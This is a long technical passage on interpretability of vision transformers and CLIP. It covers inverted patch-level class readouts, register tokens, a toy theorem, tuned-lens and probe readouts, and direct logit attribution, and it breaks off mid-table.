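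All the contrastive vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, are inverted, with values from 1.5% to 22.5%. Their early layers barely separate object from background, and the inversion grows with depth. ViT-B/16 also changes with depth, but from unexplainable to aligned.

Inversion doesn't require CLIP's softmax loss, which makes every image in a batch compete for every caption, though the softmax may strengthen it. SigLIP instead uses a sigmoid loss that treats each pair of image and caption separately. The released SigLIP encoders have no class token, so Schaffer and colleagues trained a version with one on LAION-400M, a public set of captioned images. That model's $A$ of 22.5% is the highest among the contrastive models but still well inside the inverted range.

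They also examined 29 OpenCLIP models (open reproductions of CLIP) of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. All were inverted, and they report that within an architecture, more data and longer training made the inversion stronger. Among B/16 models, $A$ fell from 13.8% for the smallest run to 2.2% for the largest. The trend is less consistent elsewhere. For L/14 models trained on 400 million images, $A$ was 6.1% after the shortest run and 7.7% after the longest. Most of the B/16 difference also disappears in the last layer, where the same two models score 16.5% and 15.2%. Scale doesn't remove the inversion, but the evidence that it strengthens the inversion depends on the layer.

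### Vector lengths and register tokens

A patch's logit depends on the length of its vector as well as its direction, so differences in length could produce a false inversion. If two patches both have a cosine of −0.3 with the class's row of $W$, the one with the longer vector gets the more negative logit. Object patches with longer vectors would then score lower than background patches even if both pointed the same way. This could have happened in all four inverted classifiers, because their average logits are negative.

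Schaffer and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores as cosines, which ignore length:

| Model | Object logit | Background logit | Object cosine | Background cosine | $A$ from cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | −10.07 | −8.33 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 8.4% |
| ViT-B/32 (SAM) | −10.09 | −8.87 | −0.33 | −0.29 | 15.2% |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | −2.99 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.002 | 4.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 | −4.73 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 1.3% |

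The inversion remains almost unchanged, so it lies in the directions of the vectors. In DeiT-S/16, the background patches are on average nearly neutral towards the correct class, while the object patches point away from it. The map therefore looks inverted mainly because the object's score is low, and there is no clear sign that information about the class has moved into the background.

Register tokens offered another explanation. A ViT sometimes reuses background patches as storage for information about the whole image, and these patches develop unusually long vectors. Registers are extra tokens that give the network somewhere else to put this information. If the storage caused the inversion, models without registers should be inverted and models with them aligned. But most of the aligned classifiers have no registers. DINOv2 comes in both versions, which allows a closer comparison:

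| DINOv2 size | $A$ without registers | $A$ with registers |
|---|---|---|
| S/14 | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| B/14 | 94.4% | 97.9% |
| L/14 | 63.5% | 41.1% |
| g/14 | 75.6% | 96.8% |

So registers don't determine the regime. They may still affect the readout, since $A$ rises by 21 points in the largest model and falls by 22 in L/14. But these are separate training runs, so some of the difference could be chance variation between them.

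### Changing the regime with data and random seeds

Real models differ in too many ways to isolate what determines their regime, so Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs on artificial images of 20 × 20 pixels. Each image contained an 8 × 8 square, the object, at a random place in random noise. For the classifiers, each of the 10 or 20 classes had its own distribution of values in the square. For the contrastive models, each square came with a matching vector in place of a caption. The networks had 12 blocks and used patches of 2 × 2 pixels, so the object covered many patches.

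The setting with the largest effect was the ratio between the spread of the object's pixel values and the spread of the background's:

| Object-to-background ratio | Classifiers tend to be | Contrastive models tend to be |
|---|---|---|
| far below 1 | aligned | inverted |
| near 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| far above 1 | inverted | inverted |

Classifiers tend to be inverted when the object varies far more than the background, even though the task is then easy and their accuracy is close to 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that inversion reflects a failure to find the object. The contrastive models can be aligned, so contrastive training doesn't force the inversion seen in CLIP.

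These are only tendencies. Each setting was trained with three random seeds, which change the starting weights and the random draws but not the task. In one contrastive setting, the three seeds produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model. Models trained on the same task performed similarly. The results exclude 11 of the 243 contrastive runs, which failed to converge. The same trends appeared when each class had its own pattern of variation and when the contrastive image encoder was half as deep.

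It's unclear how far this carries over to photographs, which have no single ratio of object to background. The differences between seeds are more worrying for anyone using the patch readout, because they mean that a model's architecture and training data may not be enough to predict its regime. Retraining DeiT-S/16 with several seeds would show whether its inversion comes from the training recipe or from one particular run.

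### A toy model with one answer and three maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can classify perfectly well with any of the three kinds of map. In their toy problem, an image is a row of $N$ numbers. One random position holds the object, and its number comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for class $i$. All other positions hold noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The number $z_n$ at position $n$ gives the following evidence for class $i$:

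$$E_{i,n} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{p_i(z_n)}{p_0(z_n)}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability density of the object's number under class $i$, and $p_0$ is that of the noise. Apart from the constant factor in front, the evidence is how many times more likely the number is under class $i$ than under noise. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all positions:

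$$\mathrm{logit}_i = \log T_i + \beta_i, \qquad T_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} E_{i,n},$$

where the constant $\beta_i$ accounts for how common and how spread out the class is.

A transformer with one attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token holds a constant 1 and its evidence for every class. The class token starts with the constant 1 and zeros for the classes. The attention layer compares only the constants, so every token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. Its value matrix, which transforms what a token collects from the others, multiplies the resulting average by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number the designer can choose. Every token therefore receives $\alpha T_i$ in its entry for class $i$. The residual connection keeps what was there before, which gives

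$$\text{class token: } \alpha T_i, \qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } E_{i,n} + \alpha T_i.$$

The output head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token, $\alpha$ cancels out. For a patch, the head takes the logarithm of

$$T_i + \frac{E_{i,n}}{\alpha}.$$

In a three-patch example, the evidence for the correct class is 8 on the object patch and 1 on each of the two background patches, so $T = 10$. The table leaves out the logarithm and $\beta_i$, which don't change the order of the patches.

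| $\alpha$ | Object patch | Each background patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.08 | 10.01 | 10 |
| −1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| −100 | 9.92 | 9.99 | 10 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the object stands out. With $\alpha = -1$, each patch's reading equals the evidence from everywhere else in the image, which is lowest at the object. With a very large positive or negative $\alpha$, the shared total outweighs the patch's own evidence and the map becomes flat. The class token's output is the same in every case, so any loss computed from that output is the same for all of these maps.

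The theorem covers every $\alpha$ above 0 and every $\alpha$ of −1 or below. It leaves out values between −1 and 0 because the logarithm can be undefined there. With $\alpha = -0.5$, for example, the object patch in the example above would give $10 - 16 = -6$, which has no real logarithm. Real ViTs usually have a linear head, so the appendix also considers the toy model without the logarithm. This version picks the same class as before and shows the same regimes for every nonzero $\alpha$, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

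The aligned and inverted results hold on average, but the order can vary in a single image because a noise value sometimes resembles the class more than the object's value does. Suppose an object patch has value $x$ and a background patch has value $y$, and let $L$ be the likelihood of a value under the class divided by its likelihood under noise. This arrangement is $L(x)/L(y)$ times as likely as the one with the values swapped. The object therefore has the stronger evidence for the class more often than not, provided that the class differs from the noise. The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether stronger evidence raises or lowers the reading.

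The proof is sound but concerns a very simple network with one attention layer and no MLP layer, normalisation or position embedding. The object fills a single patch. Each token must also have at least one more entry than there are classes, whereas ViT-Base has 768 entries for 1,000 classes. Schaffer and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the theorem shows that all three solutions exist but not which of them training would produce. It can't explain why DeiT-S/16 is inverted and DeiT-B/16 isn't.

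Another limitation is that the toy patches are read after the only block, where the loss doesn't reach them, while the main measurements on real models come from a layer that does receive a training signal. Patch states in that layer plausibly have a similar freedom to point either way. The class token receives them only through the last block's value matrix, which can reverse a sign just as the toy model's head does. The loss constrains what arrives at the class token, and several combinations of patch state and value matrix can produce the same input to it.

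### Earlier reports of inverted CLIP maps

Researchers who wanted to locate objects with CLIP had noticed the inversion years earlier and mostly treated it as a fault. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) observed that CLIP's maps favour the background and attributed this to the pooling step, which combines the patches into one image vector. To correct this, it proposed RCLIP, which just reverses the map, and ECLIP, which changes the pooling and requires further training.

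In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effect in five CLIP image encoders on four datasets. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average outside the object from the average inside. The result was negative for all 20 combinations of encoder and dataset. For ViT-B/16, it ranged from −16.7 to −23.4 percentage points. Two of the encoders were ResNets, convolutional networks to which CLIP adds a final attention layer, so inverted maps also occur outside vision transformers.

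They traced the inversion to attention between unrelated regions. Normally, an attention head derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a patch's query with every token's key to set the attention weights, and then averages the values with those weights. Their repair, CLIP Surgery, compares the patches' value vectors with each other instead:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s \cdot QK^\top)\,V \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{softmax}(s \cdot VV^\top)\,V,$$

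where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $s$ is a scaling factor. A patch now attends mainly to itself and to patches like it. On the PASCAL Context dataset, making this change in the last layer alone moved the contrast for ViT-B/16 from −16.7 to +29.1 points. Making it in several layers at once disrupted the network and gave −7.7. They avoided this by leaving the original computation in place and collecting the modified attention outputs along a second path without MLP layers. After they had also subtracted features common to all classes, the contrast reached +34.3.

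Despite the improvement, the last layer's attention can't be the only source of the inversion, because Schaffer's team found an even stronger one in the second-to-last layer of CLIP-B/16. The modified attention might work because it passes each patch through the value matrix, much as the class token would receive it. *TraceCLIP* (2026) only partly supports this idea. It confirms that CLIP's final patch states score lower on the object than elsewhere, but the value vectors of the last attention layer also located objects poorly. Multiplying them by the class token's attention to each patch worked much better.

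*Grounding Everything* (2023) generalises the repair by comparing queries with queries, keys with keys, or values with values. All three versions beat ordinary attention. The paper attributes this to similar patches becoming even more similar and forming clusters. If so, how patches are grouped matters at least as much as the choice of value matrix.

Comparing these maps with the plain reversal helps to separate what CLIP already encodes from what a repair adds. Li's team tested several methods on ViT-B/16 with a set of ImageNet images and measured the overlap between map and object:

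| Method | Change | Overlap with the object (mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP map | none | 27.9% |
| RCLIP | reverses the map | 48.0% |
| ECLIP | changes the pooling and trains further | 58.6% |
| CLIP Surgery | changes the attention at inference | 62.4% |

The overlap measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover. Reversing the map raises the overlap from 28% to 48% without changing the network. The inverted patch states therefore contain a good deal of information about where the object is, but with the opposite sign, as in the toy model with a negative $\alpha$. Reversing an unexplainable map would not recover comparable information. It would also ruin the map of an aligned model such as ViT-B/16, so one has to know which regime a model is in before reversing its map.

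CLIP Surgery produces better maps, but they come from a computation that CLIP does not perform when it matches an image with a text. The maps show what one can locate using CLIP's weights, but they are weaker evidence about which patches led CLIP to a particular answer.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) also found low similarity between the words for an object and the patches that contain it. It trained a scoring network on maps of the similarity between every text token and every patch. This network can learn that low values mark the object, so the maps don't need repairing first.

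### Why the background might score higher

Several groups have tried to explain the inversion by how the training signal reaches the patches. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) analysed the 576 patch tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 on images paired with descriptions of an object. The patches on the described object matched the text only weakly. CLIP's loss aligns only two vectors, the class token of the image and the final token of the text. The training signal reaches each patch in proportion to the attention it gets from the class token, so the patches with the most attention come to resemble the text, wherever they are in the image.

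Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that ViTs in general use the background as a shortcut. An image label doesn't give the object's location, and attention lets any patch take in information from any other. Because there are many background patches, the network spreads the object's class into them, which Shi's team calls lazy aggregation. They measure each patch's cosine similarity with the final class token and check whether the most similar patch falls inside a box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT classifier and 68.4% for a ResNet. Adding registers lowered the ViT's figure slightly, to 41.5%.

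This may not contradict the strong alignment of most ViT classifiers, because the measurements differ. Similarity with the class token reflects everything that token contains, while the patch readout uses only the correct class's row of $W$. The most similar patch can also lie in the background even when the object's patches have a higher average similarity. The 42.7% figure needs a chance level for comparison, since a randomly chosen patch would fall inside the box at a rate equal to the box's share of the image. The full distribution is more convincing because background patches dominate the highest similarities.

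Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image. Masking more than half of them, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce ViT-B/16's accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2%. Masking 70% of them, starting with the least similar, reduced accuracy by up to 60%. The readout and this form of ablation therefore rank the patches in nearly opposite orders. Shi and colleagues take the result as support for lazy aggregation, but it supports only half of the claim. It shows that the pixels of those background patches are dispensable, but not that the model later relies on the same positions to carry the class, because the network could carry the information elsewhere when a patch is masked at the input. Ablating the background tokens in a late layer, after they have taken in information from the object, would test that reliance directly.

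Two training experiments fit the account better. In a small ViT, restricting attention to small windows in all layers raised the share of hits inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. In ViT-Base, using larger patches, which leaves fewer patches for the background, raised the share from 44% to 52% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%.

The remedy that Shi's team proposes avoids this drawback. Their LaSt-ViT replaces the usual class token with an average of selected patches, choosing for each entry of the vector the patches whose values change least under smoothing. In a CLIP-type ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy was 55.8% both with the original pooling and when the model averaged the 49 most stable patches per entry. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with outlined objects, the overlap score of its patch maps rose from 10.7% to 75.8%. When the model averaged all 196 patches,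 the overlap was only 13.5%, so having the training signal reach every patch is evidently not enough to align them.

This result fits the toy theorem and lazy aggregation equally well. If aligned and inverted solutions have the same loss, a suitable change to the training should be able to select an aligned one without reducing accuracy. The result doesn't show that the original model was making a mistake. Schaffer and colleagues raise this objection to the whole line of repairs, arguing that CLIP's patch states were never trained to match text, so there was no reason to expect that they would.

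### Class-token readouts

The inversion affects patch readouts but not readouts of the final class token. Training fits the output head to that token, and in the toy model its readout is the same for every $\alpha$. Work that reads only the class token, such as Gao and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned models, doesn't depend on whether the patches are aligned.

Readouts from earlier states of the class token are less reliable than those from its final state, since the head was not fitted to them either. In principle, an early block could write the correct class into the class token with a negative sign. But the head reads the sum of all the blocks' contributions, so later blocks would have to outweigh the negative one for the model to classify the image correctly. A patch needs no such correction because the head never reads its final state. Systematic inversion is therefore less likely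 in the class token than in patches, at least in late layers, although the toy model has only one block and can't test this.

For patches, the regime has to be measured on each model, which requires only a set of outlined images and one forward pass per image. The models in which Vilas and colleagues found readable patches include ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and the MIIL variant, and the models of those types in the larger survey all have an $A$ above 97%. The inversion therefore does not affect their findings, but those findings cover only the aligned models in a more varied population.

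## Training a translator for each layer

A logit-lens reading of an early class token may be poor because the token holds little information about the class, or because it holds that information in a form the output head doesn't decode. The tuned lens, developed for language models, is meant to fix the second problem with a trained correction for each layer, called a translator. The method is largely untested on ViTs, and it is much easier to apply to the class token than to the patches.

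### Representation drift

Suppose a network marks stripes in the first entry of its vectors after block 5 and in the second entry after block 12. The head's "zebra" score depends on the second entry, so the plain lens doesn't detect the stripes at block 5. Swapping the two entries before applying the head would correct this. Belrose and colleagues call such changes representation drift.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured how representations change between layers in Pythia 12B, a language model. It computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies and which entries vary together. Matrices from layers further apart were less alike, and the final layer often differed sharply from those before it. A few entries with enormous variance cause a further problem, because layer normalisation can let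 one of them shrink all the others before they reach the head. In Pythia 12B, two such entries first appear at layer 4.

The logit lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many tokens and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits. A bias that large means the sequence of readings can't be treated as a prediction that improves as evidence accumulates. If "hay" leads at block 6 for nearly every photograph, its lead on a photograph of a zebra gives no information about the zebra. One can check a ViT for this bias simply by averaging the readings at each layer over a varied set of images.

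### The tuned lens

The tuned lens puts an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) between the state and the head. In the notation used for ViTs above, it computes

$$\mathrm{tuned}_l = W \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_l + D_l x_l + b_l).$$

Only the matrix $D_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are trained, while the network and the head $W$ stay frozen. The vector approximates the average of what the later layers would have added, which the logit lens sets to zero, and the matrix corrects for changed coordinates. Both start at zero, so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes that the released code uses this form, in which a correction is added to the state. Weight decay pulls the correction towards zero, so the tuned lens departs from the logit lens only where this improves the fit.

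To train the translator for layer $l$, one runs the model on an input, records the state $x_l$ and the model's final probabilities $p$, and computes the lens's probabilities $q_l$. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_{l,c}},$$

which is zero only when the two agree completely. Say a model with three classes looks at a horse and answers zebra 70%, horse 20%, bus 10%. A lens that gives 50%, 30% and 20% has a divergence of 0.12 bits. To reduce it, training moves the lens towards the model's own wrong answer. The true label plays no part.

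Belrose and colleagues trained each translator for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million tokens in all. Training a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every layer of the models they tested.

The choice of lens can reverse a finding about depth. For each input, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the top answer stopped changing, and compared that layer with how late in training the model had learned the input. On a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation in 8 of 11 tasks.

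The method is compatible with the ViT architecture. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) argue in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that it needs only residual blocks that normalise their input, which the standard ViT has. They trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models, and again got better predictions at every layer than with the logit lens.

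### Adapting the recipe to a ViT

The recipe needs few changes for the class token of ViT-B/16. One runs the frozen network on a set of images, stores the class token before block 1 and after each of the first 11 blocks, and trains a translator for each of these 12 states to reproduce the final class probabilities. Each translator has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 parameters. The images need no labels, but they should not come from the ViT's training set, since classifiers tend to be overconfident on images they were trained on.

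Images provide far fewer training targets than text because an image has only one final prediction, while a text has one for every token. Matching the 66 million targets of the original recipe would take about 51 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Overfitting is therefore a bigger danger, and one would have to test the lens on images it was not trained on.

The class token before block 1 is a useful check because it is the same for every image. The best a translator can do there is output the model's average prediction. If the images cover all classes equally, that average is close to uniform, so the tuned lens should give a nearly uniform prediction too, as far as the frozen head allows. The logit lens, by contrast, may assign a high probability to one class.

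Training a translator for CLIP requires choosing a target, because CLIP outputs an embedding rather than scores for a fixed list of classes. One option is to choose a list of phrases, turn the image's similarities to them into probabilities and train on the KL divergence, but the translator will then learn only what affects those probabilities. Training it to match the final embedding directly would avoid the list, but would also penalize differences that may not affect the image's similarity to any text in use.

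For patch tokens, it isn't even clear what the translator should reproduce. It could be trained to match the head's output on the patch's own final state, but the head was never trained on those states, and in an inverted model such as DeiT-S/16 a perfect translator would reproduce the inverted map. It could instead be trained to match the class token's final output, but then the loss would reward predicting "zebra" from a patch of sky as much as from a patch showing the zebra. Training the translator on the class token and applying it to the patches brings back the original problem of using a map on inputs it was not fitted to.

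### What exists for vision transformers

In 2024, Joseph listed the tuned lens among the open problems for ViTs, asking whether it would make the emoji logit lens more interpretable and whether its layer-by-layer plots would agree with those from the plain lens. Both questions still appear to be open. A search of preprints found no tuned lens trained on a ViT, CLIP or DINO encoder, and ViT studies from 2026, such as Gao et al. and Schaffer et al., use the plain lens.

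A tuned lens could help explain why, in Gao's comparison, the correct class emerged earlier in the ViTs fine-tuned on blurred images. Fine-tuning may have moved the middle-layer states closer to the head's coordinates without changing what they contain. Belrose and colleagues found that translators trained on the language model LLaMA still worked well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of it. One could likewise train translators on the original ViT and apply them to the fine-tuned ones. If the correct class still emerged earlier, a shift in coordinates would be a less likely explanation.

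The nearest result on ViTs comes from work on making them cheaper to run. Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *TOAST*, replaced whole blocks with a linear map fitted by least squares on 500 training images:

$$T = \arg\min_{T} \lVert X_e - T(X_s) \rVert^2,$$

where $X_s$ and $X_e$ hold the states after an earlier block $s$ and a later block $e$. If $e$ is the last block and the head stays frozen, this affine shortcut is close to a tuned lens with a different loss. Squared error counts every entry of the vector, while the KL divergence counts only what changes the output.

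In DeiT-S, replacing the last block this way lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.85% to 73.78%, and replacing the last two lowered it to 70.01%. Removing the last block entirely lowered accuracy by only 0.24%. A linear map can therefore do most of what the block does to the class token, so a tuned lens would probably work well near the end of this model.

Other models behave differently. DeiT models lose the most accuracy when the map replaces one of the earliest blocks, up to 11.5% on ImageNet for DeiT-S. DINOv2 models lose the most at the late blocks, up to 17.0% for the last block of the small version. Ordinary ViTs are easiest to approximate in the middle. Cannistraci and colleagues found these patterns on different datasets, with both the original head and a newly trained classifier.

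This is a problem for a tuned lens on DINOv2. Each translator has to approximate every block between its layer and the output, so all of them would have to approximate the late blocks, where a linear map does worst. An early layer could then give a poor reading because the remaining computation is nonlinear, even if the state contains everything needed for the answer.

### Linear probes

The older way of training a readout is the linear probe. It computes $V_l x_l + c_l$, learning a separate matrix $V_l$ and constants $c_l$ for each layer from the true labels. Paulo and colleagues write that the tuned lens drew in part on Alain and Bengio's work with these probes on convolutional image classifiers, so a tuned lens for ViTs would bring the idea back to vision.

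When the model mistakes the horse for a zebra, a tuned lens is trained to output "zebra", the model's prediction, while a linear probe is trained to output "horse", the correct label. If the probe succeeds, the state contained enough information to recognise the horse, but the model failed to use it. The probe is therefore useful for finding what information a state contains, but a poor guide to the model's own prediction.

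Probes can find information that the plain lens misses or inverts. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) used ImageNet labels to train probes on different kinds of token at each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. In the middle layers, ordinary patch tokens gave better classification than the class token, which overtook them only in the final layers. The plain patch readout of the same model is inverted, with an $A$ of 4.3%, but this doesn't affect a probe, because it learns its own weights and can flip the sign of a reversed direction. The patches therefore carry plenty of information about the image's class, even though their similarity to the class's text is misleading. Like any patch readout, the probes don't show where the object is.

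*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) probes ViT, DINOv2 and AIMv2 models at eight points within every block, which can show separately what information the attention layer and the MLP layer each make available.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing studies found many kinds of information in model activations between 2016 and 2019, but warn that we should be careful about what we conclude from its presence. A removal test by Vilas and colleagues gives this warning some support for ViTs, since linear probes failed to predict which tokens mattered in the test.

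In language models, the tuned lens also has a practical advantage over training a new output matrix for each layer. For GPT-2, each new matrix needs a row for each of 50,257 vocabulary items, and Belrose and colleagues found such matrices slower to train and often worse. In ViT-B/16, a new head has 768,000 weights and a translator's matrix has 589,824, but with 100 classes the head is much smaller than the translator. The tuned lens's advantage for ViTs is therefore almost entirely that it is trained to match the model's outputs instead of the labels, and a new head can be trained that way too.

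### Credit for conclusions drawn later

Using the model's own output as the target also has a drawback, because the translator learns whatever affine rule predicts that output from an early state, even though the output depends on all the blocks. Suppose that after block 3 a ViT's class token records only that an image contains a lot of green and a small yellow patch. If the model classifies most such images as "tennis ball", the translator will learn to predict "tennis ball" at block 3, though the network may not identify the ball until block 10, after combining its shape with its texture.

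Belrose and colleagues argue that their loss does not reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This is a good argument that the lens avoids the error that label-trained probes make, because being right where the model is wrong does not lower the loss. But it doesn't establish when the model reached its answer, because a translator that predicts the results of later layers gets a lower loss than one that decodes only what the network has computed so far.

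An affine map can't reproduce everything the later blocks do, which limits the problem. But the DeiT-S result shows that a linear map can reproduce most of what the last two blocks do, so a tuned lens placed just before them would show nearly the final prediction, including whatever those blocks contribute. The logit lens has the opposite fault, since it misses an answer that is already there in other coordinates. Where the two lenses disagree about when a class appears, the true layer may lie between them, but the logit lens is biased, so its reading isn't a strict bound.

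### Causal tests in language models

Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the model. They first searched the residual stream for the directions that most influence the lens's output. They measured a direction's influence by replacing the state's value along it with the dataset average and computing the KL divergence between the lens's original and new outputs. After finding the most influential direction, they looked for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. Then they made the same replacements in the model itself, ran the later layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

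At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Such directions would be expected if the lens relied on irrelevant correlations. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions had some effect on the model's output.

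A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model for different reasons, so a second test compared how changes along influential directions affected each. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text. They then checked whether the lens's and the model's probabilities shifted the same way. Agreement increased towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

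These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens picks up information the model uses. They can't rule out the tennis-ball problem, because green and yellow may also affect the model's answer. Erasing those colors would then change both the lens's output and the model's, even if the model only computes that answer seven blocks later.

The first test might well come out worse on a ViT's class token. *Lab Note* found that probes could read the label from the class token well before the last layers, but the network depended on that token only in the last layers. A tuned lens could probably read the label early too. If so, the directions it relied on in the middle layers would strongly affect the lens's output but barely affect the model's. Running the erasure test on the class token would show whether this happens, and at which layer the information the lens reads there starts to affect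 the model's output.

### A test on image tokens in language models

The closest published comparison with visual input comes from Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*. They studied vision-language models in which they froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only a small network between them on image captions. All the translators were inside the language model, so the test gives no direct evidence about the layers of the ViT.

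They trained one translator per layer on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 images. Following the original recipe, they initialized each translator as the identity and used the same weight decay and KL loss. GPT-5 then judged whether any of a token's top five words fitted the marked region or the image around it. It agreed with human annotators on 84.4% of 1,020 cases sampled from their other methods. The table gives the share of image tokens with at least one fitting word, averaged over layers.

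| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The tuned lens did better than the logit lens in one pair, by 1.8 points, and worse in the other three. The main comparison used only 100 patches per layer, so if the sample here was the same, the differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. The 9.1-point loss in the last row is less likely to be chance. In that pair, the translators helped in the early layers, but the share fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31.

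LatentLens, proposed by Krojer and colleagues, compares an image token with stored states of words from about three million short image descriptions and returns the closest matches, without using the output head. Its high scores show that the image tokens contain readable information that both of the other lenses miss. Drift within the language model is probably not the main reason they miss it, because image tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their own input state up to the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The image tokens already resembled word states from the middle layers when they entered the language model, and those layers are far from the output head.

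A tuned lens could fail this test even if it closely matches the model's final output, as it is trained to do. The connecting network's training loss is computed only on the words of the caption, so nothing trains the language model's output at an image token to describe the patch. When an image contained written words, the logit lens tended to give plausible next words instead of the ones shown. A translator that matches the final output more closely may reproduce more of these continuations. Patch tokens in a ViT have the same problem.

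Poor training is another possible cause. With vectors of 4,096 entries, each translator has about 16.8 million parameters to fit, and 2,000 images may be too few, even though each image supplies hundreds of tokens. The sharp drop in the late layers supports this explanation, because the states there are already close to the final one and need little correction. Measuring the KL divergence on image tokens from new images would help distinguish the two explanations. If the tuned lens matches the final output well on these tokens but its words still don't describe the patches, the problem is the training target.

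## Splitting the output into the contributions of heads and MLP layers

A lens, plain or tuned, reads the running total in the residual stream at one point. If "zebra" first ranks highest after block 10, any of that block's 12 heads or its MLP layer may be responsible, and so may earlier components whose combined effects only now put it on top. Direct logit attribution separates these contributions by applying the output head to what each component adds. It needs no training, and the scores sum exactly to the model's logit as long as one treats part of the final normalisation as fixed.

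### From a sum of vectors to a sum of logits

Let the vectors $u_j$ be the class token's starting vector and the outputs of ViT-B/16's 156 components, which add up to the final class token (the formula again omits constant offsets inside the layers). The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the final normalisation's first step amounts to subtracting from each vector its own mean $\bar u_j$. With $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ again standing for the normalisation's standard deviation, scale and shift, the logit of class $c$ is

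$$\mathrm{logit}_c = \sum_j d_{c,j} + w_c\cdot\beta, \qquad d_{c,j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_{c,i}\,\gamma_i\,(u_{j,i}-\bar u_j),$$

where $d_{c,j}$ is the direct contribution of component $j$ to class $c$.

Adding up the contributions from the start to block $l$ gives almost the same result as the logit lens at block $l$, except that the lens divides by the standard deviation of the state at that layer, while attribution always divides by that of the final state. Attribution therefore keeps the sizes comparable, whereas the lens scales up a weak early vector. Attribution also avoids the problem in Vilas and colleagues' count of layers that raise the correct class, because a layer that adds 1 to a score of 3 gets a contribution of +1.

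### What holding the normalisation fixed assumes

The split is exact for a given forward pass, but using it to predict the output without one of the components can give the wrong answer, because $\sigma$ depends on all of them together.

Suppose two components add 12 and 8 to the zebra score before it is divided by $\sigma = 4$. Their direct contributions are 3 and 2, for a logit of 5. With $\sigma$ held at 4, removing the second component leaves a logit of 3. But if that component supplied most of the variation in the final state, $\sigma$ might drop to 2 without it, and the logit would be 12/2 = 6. Removing a component with a positive contribution would then raise the logit from 5 to 6.

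The division is the same for every class, so apart from the constant terms it can't change which class scores highest. It does change the margin and therefore the probabilities. Removing a component also changes the input to every later layer, and direct contributions don't include this indirect effect.

CLIP also divides the image vector by its length, because its score is a cosine. For a given image, this length is the same for all texts, so one can treat it as fixed in the same way.

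### Logit differences and centring

A softmax ignores anything that raises all the logits equally. A component can therefore make a large contribution to "zebra" without affecting the answer at all. Take three components and three classes:

| Component | Zebra | Horse | Bus | Zebra minus horse | Zebra minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

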